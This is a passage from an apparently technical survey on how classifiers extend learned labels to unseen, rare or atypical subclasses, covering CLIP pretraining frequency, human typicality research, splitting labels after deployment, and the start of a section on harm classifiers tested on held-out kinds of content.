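Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. Their measurements on Living-17 agree with it, though the difference between seen and unseen subclasses is small. Fine-tuning moved the representations of seen subclasses by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unseen ones by 0.0167. Retraining the last layer before fine-tuning made both distances nearly 20 times smaller. Fine-tuning alone remained at a disadvantage even when it was stopped at the best point for the shifted data.

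The advice to preserve pretrained features applies only when those features are good. With an older pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on the unseen subclasses of Living-17, while retraining only the last layer scored 66%. The theory assumes good features, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network could acquire them by pretraining on inputs like the new ones. Their work is therefore mainly about how to keep good pretrained features. It does not show that pretraining produces good features for subclasses absent from the pretraining data.

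### Accuracy and frequency in the pretraining data

CLIP and similar models learn from captioned pictures. They can classify a photograph without labelled examples for the task by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a Dalmatian". Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification, which may suggest that the classes are new to the model. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) checked how often the classes had appeared in the pretraining data.

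They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted each one in pretraining collections of 3 million to 400 million pictures. A picture counted only if the concept's name was in the caption and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

If b were 8 points, increasing a concept's pictures from 100 to 1,000 would add 8 points, and increasing them to 10,000 would add another 8. The trend appeared across several network designs and pretraining collections. It persisted when the researchers removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million, so near-copies do not explain it. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that frequency also predicts how well CLIP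 handles new combinations of concepts.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in every collection, and they were largely the same concepts each time. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on standard ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap was narrowing for the largest models.

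These results cover rare concepts better than absent ones, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and the line gives no prediction for a concept with no pictures. They also score the model on exact names, so a model that confuses a wormsnake with another snake gets no credit, even though a system with a rule about snakes would still treat the animal correctly. Nobody has yet shown that accuracy on the superclass follows the frequency of the subclass in the same way.

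### Withholding a concept from a multimodal model

Deliberately removing a concept from training gives firmer evidence than counting. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) does this for one stage of training. Many multimodal models join a pretrained vision network to a pretrained language model through an adapter, a small component that translates image representations into a form the language model can use. The adapter learns from images paired with text.

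The researchers removed a few simple concepts from the paired data, choosing ones that both the vision network and the language model had already learned. They then ran the finished model on about 100 pictures of each concept.

| Concepts named or matched correctly | Withheld from paired data | Included |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that matches pictures to text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small model that writes captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
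| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The models failed even though both the vision network and the language model had the concept. Gideoni and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between how pictures relate to each other in the vision network and how words relate to each other in the language model. Suppose that, in the vision network, the vector for "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes". A linear adapter that has learned to translate horses and stripes will then translate a zebra into the sum of those two words' vectors, which is correct only if the same sum holds in the language model. In tests of analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", text models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%.

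The researchers expect this mismatch to persist in larger models because it comes from the data. The caption "green", for instance, leaves out the exact shade. But their largest model, which was small by 2026 standards, did far better than the other two. They also have not shown that removing the mismatch would fix the failure.

The test again required the exact name. LLaVA described a pizza as a large round pie with a crust, which a rule about food would still cover. But it mistook an umbrella for a kite. A model that knows the word "umbrella" may still fail to apply a developer's written rule, such as "never touch an umbrella", to a picture of one.

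### Kinds that are rare, recent or unnamed

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) treats unseen subclasses as a special case of scarce ones. This suits web-scale pretraining, where subclasses are more often scarce than unseen because few things with a common name are completely absent from the web. Scarcity is hard to measure when a company does not publish its training data.

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 CLIP-type models on 560 unusual concepts, including fine-grained, culturally specific, fictional and time-dependent ones. They counted a concept as recognized if the similarity score between the picture and its phrase exceeded a threshold set on ordinary pictures. No model recognized more than 79.8% of the full set or 59.6% of a harder subset. Fine-grained kinds and textures were the hardest category, and models recognized an average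 of 24.6% of those in the harder subset.

Those figures are low partly because of how the pictures were selected. Luo and colleagues built the harder subset from pictures that an early CLIP model matched poorly with their phrases, which probably also brought in pictures that the web search had mislabelled. This selection also makes progress since 2021 look larger, because the 2021 models were all early CLIP versions. Average recognition on this subset was 51.4% for the 2024 models and 52.4% for the 2025 models, but the 2025 group consisted of four versions of a single model.

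Recent subclasses are more clearly absent from a model's training data, because those data end at some date. Time-dependent and fictional concepts were the only ones for which recognition rose on both sets between the 2024 and 2025 groups. Newer training data might explain the gain on time-dependent concepts, but Luo and colleagues did not select concepts by checking what any model had trained on.

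Pretraining data may contain hidden subclasses that have no name yet, such as an undescribed beetle species whose photographs are captioned "beetle". The network may represent this species differently from other beetles, but no phrase identifies it, so counting captions will miss it.

If a breeder produces a new kind of dog next year, today's models will not have seen its name or any pictures of it. They could then recognize it as a dog only by features it shares with older breeds. Subclasses that first appear after a model's training cutoff would therefore test pretrained models better than BREEDS does, provided that people agree on which superclass the new subclasses belong to.

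## Typical and atypical members of a category

Developers would like to know in advance whether a system is likely to apply a learned label to a new subclass. A natural guess is that it will label ordinary-looking members correctly and fail on the odd ones. Psychologists study this difference as typicality, or how good an example of its category people judge a member to be. Most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Read the Sequences' *Typicality and Asymmetrical Similarity* describes how people also press a "true" button faster for statements about more typical members, such as "A robin is a bird".

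Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied what makes a category member typical. They used six categories, including fruit, vehicle and weapon, with 20 members each. Earlier volunteers had rated the members for typicality on a seven-point scale, and 400 students then listed the members' attributes. Each attribute was scored by how many members of the category had it, so an attribute shared by 15 of the 20 vehicles added 15 points to each of those vehicles' totals. A member's total was its family resemblance. Members ranked in almost the same order by family resemblance as by typicality, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order).

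Hardly any attribute belonged to all 20 members of a category. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) shared 36 attributes, but the five least typical, which included skates and elevators, shared only 2. A network that learned "vehicle" from the typical five could therefore rely on any of those 36 attributes, but at least 34 of them are missing from one or more of the atypical five.

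### Prototypes, exemplars and a penguin

On the prototype account, a person keeps an average of each category's members (the prototype) and gives a new thing the label of the nearest prototype. On the exemplar account, the person remembers individual members and compares the new thing with all of them. On either account, the person gives a new subclass some label, but which label may depend on the account.

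Suppose two features, each on a scale from 0 to 10, describe an animal. The first is how well it flies, and the second is how much it has the beak and feathers of a bird. The bird prototype is at (8.5, 9), the fish prototype is at (1.5, 1.5), and a penguin, absent from the training data, is at (2, 6). Its distances from the two prototypes are

bird: √(6.5² + 3²) ≈ 7.2  and  fish: √(0.5² + 4.5²) ≈ 4.5

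so the prototype account makes it a fish. If the second feature counts four times in the squared distance, the result changes:

bird: √(6.5² + 4 × 3²) ≈ 8.8  and  fish: √(0.5² + 4 × 4.5²) ≈ 9.0

The penguin is now classified as a bird, but by a narrow margin. Its features and the prototypes have not changed, so the label depends on how the features are weighted.

Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, would choose this weighting if flying had a variance of 4 within each category and beaks and feathers each had a variance of 1. If every bird in the training data flew well, flying would vary less and get more weight, and the classifier would again label the penguin a fish. Including hens and ostriches in the training data would help by making flight a less reliable feature of birds.

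The exemplar account can classify the penguin correctly without changing the weights. Suppose the training data consist of ten fish at (1.5, 1.5), a puffin at (3, 7), and nine other birds near (9.1, 9.2), which keeps the bird average at (8.5, 9). If an animal's similarity to the penguin is e to the power of minus its distance, the puffin contributes 0.24, the other nine birds together less than 0.01, and the ten fish together 0.11. The puffin alone therefore outweighs the fish, and the penguin is classified as a bird. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that networks did better on new subclasses when training had covered many old ones.

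A network's output layer works differently from both accounts. Its score is a weighted sum, which depends on how far the representation points along the direction for that label. With equal feature weights, comparing the penguin's distances from the two prototypes amounts to checking whether

7v₁ + 7.5v₂ > 74.4

where 7 and 7.5 are the differences between the prototypes. The penguin scores 59 and falls short. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* defines typicality in a simplified network in a similar way: the 2018 paper uses an item's position along the category's axis, and proves that this position correlates with the network's performance.

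An imaginary creature at (10, 10) scores 145, higher than the prototype, the best example of a bird, which scores 127. Inbar and Golan (2025) point out in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* that a linear boundary gives higher scores to extreme members than to central ones.

### Network scores and human ratings of photographs

*Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) compared the output scores of neural networks with human ratings of typicality. Thirty people rated 16 new photographs in each of eight categories, such as bananas and teapots, and three networks trained to recognise 1,000 classes scored the same photographs. The average rank correlation between the networks' scores and the human ratings was 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.92 between two halves of the human raters. An older method without a deep network reached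 0.28.

Correlations differed greatly between categories, at 0.73 to 0.82 for bananas but only 0.07 to 0.38 for teapots. People rated bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, but one network did the opposite, perhaps because its training set contained few bed pillows. People also rated a spotless yellow banana as more typical than a spotted banana or a greenish plantain, while the network scored all three about equally. Perhaps the network learned what bananas are usually like, while people compared them with an ideal.

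Lake and colleagues chose photographs that varied as much as possible, which makes the order easier to predict. Inbar and Golan used a harder test, in which people had picked the most and least typical of five photographs in each of 785 categories. They tested prototype, exemplar and linear-boundary models on the representations of five vision transformers, including CLIP. The best of the 15 combinations, a prototype model on the representations of an ImageNet classifier, predicted both picks correctly 15.3% of the time, though it was not significantly better than every other combination. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, and other people's choices predicted an individual's about 33% of the time. The linear boundary was the most accurate classifier but did not predict typicality best.

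Networks do worse at ranking subclasses within a broad category by typicality. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, measured typicality in 27 categories by counting how many of 250 people named each member within 30 seconds. For each member, such as a robin, they averaged a vision network's representations of many pictures and measured how close the result was to the average for the whole category, such as birds. No vision network's correlation with the human order exceeded 0.15. CLIP reached 0.41 when it compared the words alone, but only 0.095 when it scored pictures against the category name. CLIP classifies photographs by scoring them against category names, so a low score is poor evidence that people would find the animal atypical. CLIP may do better with actions. *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations*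 reports that distances between CLIP representations account well for how typical people find actions.

Ordinary objects can also appear in atypical surroundings. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested five families of vision models on common objects with and without the objects that usually appear near them. Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower in the unusual settings, and training on billions of images did not remove the gap. Like the cow on sand, these were familiar objects missing their usual spurious correlate, not unseen subclasses.

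### Typicality in language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined more than 40 language models using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. They clustered the models' representations of the words and compared the clusters with the human categories. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. They then tested whether items that people rated as more typical of a category were also more similar to the category's name in the models' representations, as "robin" might be to "bird". BERT, an older model, reached a correlation of 0.38, but most models of the kind used in chatbots stayed below 0.15.

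Shani and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between compression and meaning, which they measure by adding two costs:

cost = bits + β · spread

The bits measure how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. Dividing eight items into two groups of four gives 1 bit, because knowing the group halves the possibilities, while eight groups of one give 3 bits. The spread is the average squared distance between the items and the centre of their group, and β sets its weight. The models' clusters always had a lower total of bits and weighted spread than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively and that people keep distinctions useful for other purposes. But the clusters came from k-means, which looks for groups with the smallest spread, so the measure favoured them.

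Word representations may also understate what a model can do when asked directly. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (2025), Gupta, Haarer and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how typical members of eight categories were, from 1 to 10. The average correlation with human data was 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French, but 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese figure is hard to interpret because the human data came from children. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) found that models working in Italian picked the more typical of two members more reliably when the difference in typicality was large.

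When a model is asked for an example, it favours typical ones more than people do. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name a member of each of 96 categories. In the 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up on average 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree and 31% of people's. Only 3 of the models' 828 answers for a fruit were "orange", which 14% of people gave first.

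This suggests that even if the models can recognise an orange as a fruit, training examples that developers generate with them could include almost no atypical subclasses. Asking for unusual examples might not solve this. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were "durian" or "rambutan".

### Does distance from the training subclasses predict error?

A direct test would hold out many subclasses, measure how typical each one is or how far it lies from the training subclasses, and check whether atypical or distant ones get the wrong coarse label more often. No published study seems to have done exactly this. The BREEDS splits come closest. Accuracy was lowest when the held-out subclasses came from distant branches of the hierarchy, but this result compares whole splits, not individual subclasses.

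*Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) ranks thousands of ImageNet concepts by how far their meanings are from the 1,000 standard classes and divides them into five levels of 1,000 concepts each. Networks trained on the standard classes performed worse at the more distant levels. However, the study fitted a new classifier at each level, so it measures how useful the networks' representations remain for new concepts, not how far the original labels extend to them.

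Species data show that a label's breadth matters. *Digital Taxonomist* (2021) tested a plant classifier on 330 species missing from its training data.

| Level of the label | Accuracy, trained species | Accuracy, unseen species |
|---|---|---|
| Genus | 83.4% | 24.3% |
| Family | 87.3% | 41.9% |
| Order | 88.5% | 50.2% |
| Class | 97.2% | 85.6% |

A value attached to a class of plants would apply to most of the new species, but one attached to a genus would miss three-quarters of them. There are fewer broad labels to choose from, which explains part of the rise from genus to class. The averages do not show whether species with close relatives in the training data did better.

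Two other studies suggest that relatedness can matter. *Discovering Novel Biological Traits From Images Using Phylogeny-Guided Neural Networks* (2023) built the evolutionary tree of fish into a network's training. The network gave each of three unseen species a code closest to that of the trained species with the same immediate ancestor. In *InfoTaxa* (2026), classifiers placed specimens of unseen species in the right genus 73.2% of the time from images and 60.3% from DNA. DNA was much better for matching two specimens of the same unseen species, at 99.0% against 78.0%, so information that separates subclasses well is not always the best for assigning a new one to its superclass.

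Distance in a biological or verbal hierarchy may also differ from distance in the network. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) compared WordNet distances with those in an image network for 4,950 pairs of concepts and found a correlation of only 0.155. Where the two disagreed, the accuracy of artificial agents learning new words tracked the network's distances. This makes the network's distances the more promising predictor, although they did not reveal unseen subclasses in Su and colleagues' networks trained on coarse labels.

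### Atypical members are still members

Members of a category vary in how typical they are, but often all of them fully belong to it. People answer "A penguin is a bird" more slowly than the same sentence about a typical bird, but they still answer "true". Rosch and Mervis made the same distinction in their instructions, which described a Pekinese as a less "doggy" dog than a retriever, but still a dog.

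Some categories have uncertain edges. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged 540 possible members in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their answers between sessions. A system might reasonably ask a person whether a rule about furniture covers bookends. A penguin, however, is clearly a bird, even though it looks unusual for one.

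Scaling a value by a network's confidence can give too little weight to atypical members of a category. Suppose a nature reserve penalises a drone by 100 points for disturbing a bird, multiplied by the network's confidence that the animal is a bird. If the confidence is 0.98 for a robin and 0.55 for a penguin, the penalties are 98 and 55, although the reserve wants to protect both equally. Multiplying by confidence makes sense when the network is calibrated on that kind of animal. If it labels every penguin correctly at a confidence of 0.55, the discount is a mistake. With unseen subclasses, the more common problem is overconfidence, often in the wrong label.

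Human typicality ratings would be no better as a scale. In Rosch and Mervis's ratings, fists are a more typical weapon than rockets or poison, so a security system that scaled its response by typicality would treat fists as a more serious threat than either. A wheelchair ranks just above a tank as a typical vehicle, but a ban on vehicles in a park would presumably apply only to the tank.

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) describes a related error in programs that score how well a picture matches a description. The error occurs when a program scores a typical-looking picture that contradicts part of the description at least as highly as a correct but less typical one. An image generator trained to maximize such scores could learn to produce typical pictures at the expense of correct ones.

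Whether a property of a category holds for an unusual member often depends on why the member is unusual. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) give the example that airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but not broken ones. They tested 12 language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 199 such pairs of category and property. Models of every size had trouble adjusting to the context, especially when it weakened the link between category and property, as a broken engine does. When they trained a small model from scratch, repeating the bare rule made it worse at adjusting, while a mixture of rules, examples and exceptions made it better.

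## Splitting a label after the model is deployed

A self-driving car might have a rule to overtake anything stopped at the kerb that its classifier labels "vehicle". Suppose the company expands to a city where drivers must wait behind a school bus while children get off. The classifier now needs a separate "school bus" label, and the overtaking rule should stay the same for all other vehicles.

The old training photographs may contain school buses labelled "vehicle", but if the first city had no school buses, the company has to collect new photographs. Research on splitting labels mostly covers subclasses already in the data, because the experiments take their old and new images from the same collections.

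### From 66 street classes to 116

Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs with a label for every pixel, went through such a change. The 2017 version had 66 classes, and the 2021 version has 124, of which researchers use 116 for evaluation. Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *CLEO*, compared the two sets of labels for the same images and traced the new classes back to ten old ones. "Billboard" was split entirely into several kinds of sign, while "road" lost only some of its area to new classes such as road shoulders and parking aisles. Fourteen new classes, including traffic islands, had previously been "unlabelled".

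Some classes also merged. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a new class that can combine children with police officers. A car that had to give children more room than police officers could no longer tell the two apart from the merged label alone.

### Relabelling old photographs or labelling new ones

Mapillary's owners relabelled their old images, whereas the makers of Argoverse, another driving dataset, labelled new images when they separated school buses from other buses. Lin and colleagues compared the two strategies for a developer who can afford only a fixed number of labels.

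In their largest image-classification test, the researchers first trained a ResNet-50 to sort 50,000 iNaturalist photographs into 123 biological orders. The task then changed to naming 810 species. The developer could relabel the 50,000 old photographs by species or label 50,000 new ones. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks on both sets with species labels throughout, which requires twice as many species labels. The table gives accuracy averaged over the species.

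| Training on species | New photographs labelled | Old photographs relabelled | Both sets labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 65.7% | 65.8% | 73.1% |
| From the previous network, all layers trained | 73.6% | 71.3% | 84.5% |
| From the previous network, only a new output layer trained | 50.8% | 54.6% | 54.1% |

(The paper's introduction gives 65.4% for training from random weights on new photographs, but that is the result for CIFAR-100.)

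The last row shows that training a new output layer may not be enough to split a label. The representation kept some information about species after coarse training, but the new layer could not extract enough of it.

Starting from the previous network and training all its layers worked much better than starting afresh. The extra photographs from the first stage cannot fully explain this, because the advantage was largest, at 11 points, when both networks trained on all 100,000 photographs. Two stages may have helped simply because the training was longer. On CIFAR-100, with 10,000 photographs in each stage, starting from the previous network gave almost no advantage.

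### Correcting guessed labels with the old ones

The two labelling strategies perform similarly so far, but a developer who labels new photographs can also train on the old ones. Lin and colleagues first tried joint training, in which one network has two output layers, one for orders and one for species. The old photographs train the layer for orders, and the new ones train both. This raised species accuracy from 73.6% to 83.0%.

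Another option is to train a network on the new photographs, use it to predict species labels for the old ones, and then train a second network on both the real and predicted labels. When the predictions were made without using the old labels, accuracy was at most 79.6%.

Some guesses contradict the existing label. Suppose an old photograph is labeled "vehicle", and the network's guess is 0.28 for school bus, 0.12 for other vehicle and 0.60 for building. Filtering discards the guess because its most probable label is not a vehicle. Conditioning sets "building" to zero and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.40, which gives 0.70 for school bus and 0.30 for other vehicle.

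The best combination used conditioned guesses and also trained the network to give a high total probability to the species within each old photograph's order. It reached 84.3%, which is within run-to-run variation of the 84.5% upper bound from labelling everything by species. Joint training had already closed most of the gap to that bound, so keeping the old labels in some form mattered more than the exact method.

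Conditioning assumes that the old labels are right, as they were in this test, where orders and species came from the same taxonomy. The radiologists who labelled MURA often marked worn joints as normal. Conditioning on those labels would rule out "degenerative disease" for scans of those joints, however high a probability the new model gave it.

The results are less clear on Mapillary, where the score is intersection over union: the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. With 2,500 images in each stage, training on the new images alone scored 30.4 and joint training scored 31.05. Adding up the fine probabilities scored 31.04, and Lin and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the merged classes, which do not have a single parent. The best method scored 31.4, against an upper bound of 31.7, but each figure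 comes from one run.

Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should always label new data. Their Mapillary results support this only if the developer also uses the old labels. Without the old labels, and with 9,000 images in each stage, relabelling did slightly better than labelling new images (35.0 against 34.1). Lin and colleagues also left out the cost of collecting new photographs, which is small for a fleet of cars that already records video but could be large for a hospital.

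### How a split starts inside the network

After a split, the network needs an output for each new label. The developer could start these outputs from random weights, but the parent label's output already responds to the right kind of input. *HyperFlow* (Béchaz, Buecher and colleagues, 2026) uses the parent's output as the starting point in a system that tracks changes in land use from aerial photographs of France.

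In their network, each class has a prototype and a bias. The prototype is a point on the edge of a disc, and a pixel's score for the class depends on where its representation lies relative to that point. The bias is a number added to the score. The disc uses hyperbolic geometry, in which space expands rapidly towards the edge and leaves room for categories that keep branching. To split a class, the researchers:

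1. copy the parent's prototype p once for each child;
2. add a small random vector ε to each copy and move the result back to the edge;
3. copy the parent's bias a unchanged;
4. freeze the parent's prototype, then train the children and the rest of the network on the new labels.

In symbols, the first three steps are

p_child = (p + ε) / ‖p + ε‖  and  a_child = a

Before the fourth step, the children's scores are almost identical because the model still treats each child class as it treated the parent. If "vegetation" has just been split into "forest" and "crops", a wood scores about the same for both, and the noise determines which label it gets. Any useful difference between the two classes comes from the later training.

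Copying can nevertheless change the coarse answer if the system adds up the children's probabilities. Suppose the old network gave 0.6 to "building" and 0.4 to "vehicle", and "vehicle" is then split into two exact copies. The three outputs are in the ratio 0.6 : 0.4 : 0.4, so their probabilities are about 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. "Building" is still the most probable single label, but the total for vehicles is 0.57. With ten copies it would be 0.87. When a label is split into m children, subtracting log m from each child's bias prevents this. Further training may also correct it, but Béchaz and colleagues do not report the coarse answers before and after a split.

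This inheritance takes place in the classifier, and the car's rules don't mention "school bus" until someone adds it. Giving each child label its parent's value is a natural default, similar to de Blanc's mapping between an agent's old and new models of the world. But the company split the label because that default was wrong for school buses.

Béchaz and colleagues refined 4 classes into 32 in six steps. The intersection-over-union score fell from 62.0 to 16.1, partly because 32 classes are harder to tell apart than 4. On a score that combines land use with detected changes, refining the classes gradually reached 13.8, compared with 9.1 for training on all 32 at once. Starting related prototypes close together raised the all-at-once score only to 10.0, so most of the benefit came from the gradual training.

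### Splitting with five examples, or without the old data

A company may have only a few photographs of the new subclass. In *Coarse-To-Fine Incremental Few-Shot Learning*, Xiang, Tan and colleagues (2021) consider a network that recognises a basenji only as a dog and must learn the breed from a handful of examples. Their method, Knowe, first trains the network on coarse labels, with a contrastive task to keep the representations useful for finer distinctions. It then learns a weight vector for each fine label, scales the vectors to the same length so that new labels do not dominate, and freezes them.

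*Hyperbolic Coarse-to-Fine Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Dai and Xiang, 2025) moved this method into hyperbolic space and generated extra training examples from the estimated spread of each class. With five photographs per subclass, accuracy on the 100 subclasses of CIFAR-100 rose from 44.7% to 46.4%. On a set of satellite images, it rose from 49.0% to 51.5%.

A label's answers can change even when its weights are frozen, because the model chooses from a single list of old and new labels. A photograph that was labelled "dog" can become "basenji" even though its score for "dog" is unchanged. Dai and Xiang define a coarse forgetting rate, the share of the original coarse accuracy that the network loses. A fall from 75% to 60% would give a rate of 0.2. They report this rate only in combination with forgetting of the fine labels. The combined rate hardly changed on CIFAR-100, at 0.42,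 and fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on the satellite images.

Privacy rules or storage limits may also prevent a company from keeping its old images. Networks that train only on new data often lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy, distillation, penalises the new network when its predictions differ from the old one's. After a split, this can penalise correct answers. Suppose the old network gives 0.9 to "vehicle" for a bicycle, and the new one gives 0.7 to "bicycle" and 0.2 to what remains of "vehicle". Distillation would penalise the drop from 0.9 to 0.2, even though "bicycle" is correct. Muralidhara and colleagues add the new network's probabilities for the parent and its children before comparing, which in this example gives 0.9 and therefore no penalty.

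They tested this method, MoOn, on Mapillary and on Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, where they split seven broad classes into 19. The table gives intersection-over-union scores after the last split. Joint training here means training once on all the data with the final labels.

| | Classes never split | Classes split off | Remainders of split classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, MoOn (five splitting steps) | 90.2 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
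| Cityscapes, joint training | 90.3 | 61.2 | 48.0 |
| Mapillary, MoOn (all splits at once) | 26.7 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Mapillary, MoOn (ten splitting steps) | 9.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Mapillary, joint training | 28.4 | 22.7 | 25.8 |

On Cityscapes, MoOn averaged 39.3 over all 19 classes, compared with 28.9 for the best of three existing methods. But it still did poorly on rare subclasses. The group of classes split off in the same step as buses scored 0.7, compared with 64.0 under joint training. On Mapillary, splitting classes in ten separate steps lost most of the performance that a single step had preserved, even on classes that never split.

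### Whether the old answer survives

A company that keeps its rule for vehicles needs to know how many objects the old model correctly labelled as vehicles are no longer labelled that way after the split. None of these studies reports this number for coarse labels obtained by adding up the probabilities of the fine labels. Lin and colleagues score only the newest labels. MoOn's training preserves the total for a parent and its children, but its evaluation scores them separately. A low score for a subclass can be harmless to the old rule, since a bicycle mislabelled as a bus is still counted as a vehicle.

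The species results set a lower limit on order accuracy, because whenever the most probable species is correct, so is its order. Taking the order from the 84.3% network's top species label would therefore give the right order at least 84.3% of the time, averaged over species. This figure cannot be compared directly with the original network's 64.2% accuracy, which is averaged over orders. The averages also do not show whether the new network misclassifies some photographs that the old one classified correctly.

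*IIRC* (Abdelsalam, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly whether a network that learns "polar bear" after "bear" still labels a polar bear as a bear. Each training image came with only one label at a time, but the network could give several in the test. After ten rounds of new classes, one of the better methods still labelled pickup trucks as vehicles 94% of the time and whales as aquatic mammals every time. A simpler method, which kept training on some old examples, gave only labels from the latest round.

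The errors in the opposite direction were worse. The better method labelled 44% of vehicles as pickup trucks, although only 12.5% were. Even if it recognised every real pickup, it must have mislabelled at least 36% of the other vehicles. The old rule would still work fairly well after such a split, but an exception made for the new subclass would also be applied to much of the old class. For example, a self-driving car with this fault would mistake many parked vans for school buses and wait behind them.

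Abdelsalam and colleagues found that storing all the old images did not solve the problem. A network given every old image with only its original label did worse than one whose old images also received the new labels.

The order in which a network learns superclasses and subclasses also affects how much it forgets. In *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Alyamac, Janmeda and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two CIFAR-100 superclasses, vehicles and reptiles, and on their ten subclasses. A ResNet-18 that learned the superclasses first gained 2.5 percentage points of superclass accuracy while learning the subclasses, but one that learned the subclasses first lost 6.6 points of subclass accuracy while learning the superclasses. A much smaller network lost more when it learned the superclasses first (14.9 points) than when it learned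 them second (2.5 points).

The ResNet-18 result probably arose because a network that learns to tell buses from lizards also learns to tell vehicles from reptiles, whereas one trained on coarse labels need not learn to tell lizards from snakes. The evidence is thin because each figure comes from one run and vehicles look very different from reptiles. The networks also had separate output layers for coarse and fine labels, so the experiment did not test summing fine-label probabilities to get coarse ones.

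Freezing the network can protect accuracy on fine labels but reduce it on coarse ones. Wang, Twardowski and colleagues (2026), in *Online Continual Learning with Dynamic Label Hierarchies*, studied networks that receive coarse and fine labels in any order. On iNaturalist, a method with frozen features ended with 26.8% accuracy on fine labels, compared with 11.6% for ordinary training with some rehearsal. But its accuracy averaged over all levels and all of training was lower, at 67.2% against 71.7%. The researchers attribute this to coarse classes having to take in new subclasses as they arrive, which requires features that can still change. Their method combines a frozen network with a trainable one and did better on both measures, at 40.1% and 78.3%.

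### Adding a subclass that the old data lacked

If the training photographs included no school buses, the model has no school-bus subgroup within "vehicle" to split off. One way to add school buses is to treat them as a new class. *Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that flags an unfamiliar image, asks a person for its label, and stores the average representation of each new class. If the average over n examples is μ, a new example with representation z changes it to (nμ + z)/(n + 1). The rest of the network stays frozen, so the update does not alter what it has learned about other classes.

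The system first has to notice that the bus is unfamiliar, and distance-based detection often failed on new subclasses in Su and colleagues' tests. The new average also has no connection to "vehicle". *When Classes Evolve* (2026) describes a related problem with classes whose members change form over time. Giving each stage a separate label cuts the link between the stages.

Someone therefore has to record correctly that a school bus is a vehicle. In their iNaturalist test, Wang and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.9% when they removed 40% of the links between coarse and fine labels, and to 73.1% when they corrupted 40% of the links instead. If the school bus's link were missing, the car would not apply its rules for vehicles to the bus, and if the link were wrong, the car would apply its rules for something else.

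## Harm and toxicity classifiers on kinds of content held out of training

Labels such as "toxic", "harmful" and "preferred" contain an evaluation. The label "dog" only describes an animal, so a railway must decide separately whether dogs may travel. If a classifier learns "harmful" from requests about violence and fraud, then gives the same label to a request for pirated books, it has extended that evaluation to a new subclass. Holding out kinds of harm from training is therefore the closest test of whether a learned value extends to cases missing from its examples. The standard is still human judgement, since the people who label the test set decide whether pirated books count as harmful.

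Such a classifier can make two errors. It can let through harmful content of a new kind, or block harmless content because it resembles a known harm. Recall (another name for sensitivity) is the share of harmful content that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged content that really is harmful. Most studies combine them in one score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.67. Swapping the two values gives the same score, so F1 alone does not show whether a classifier misses harmful content or flags harmless content.

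### Hate speech against different groups

CivilComments, which Koh and colleagues included in WILDS, set an early standard for measuring toxicity classifiers on each demographic group. It contains 448,000 online comments divided into 16 demographic domains, and a classifier has to do well on each without being told which group a comment concerns. Every domain occurs in the training data, so the dataset tests for uneven performance across known groups, not generalization to new ones.

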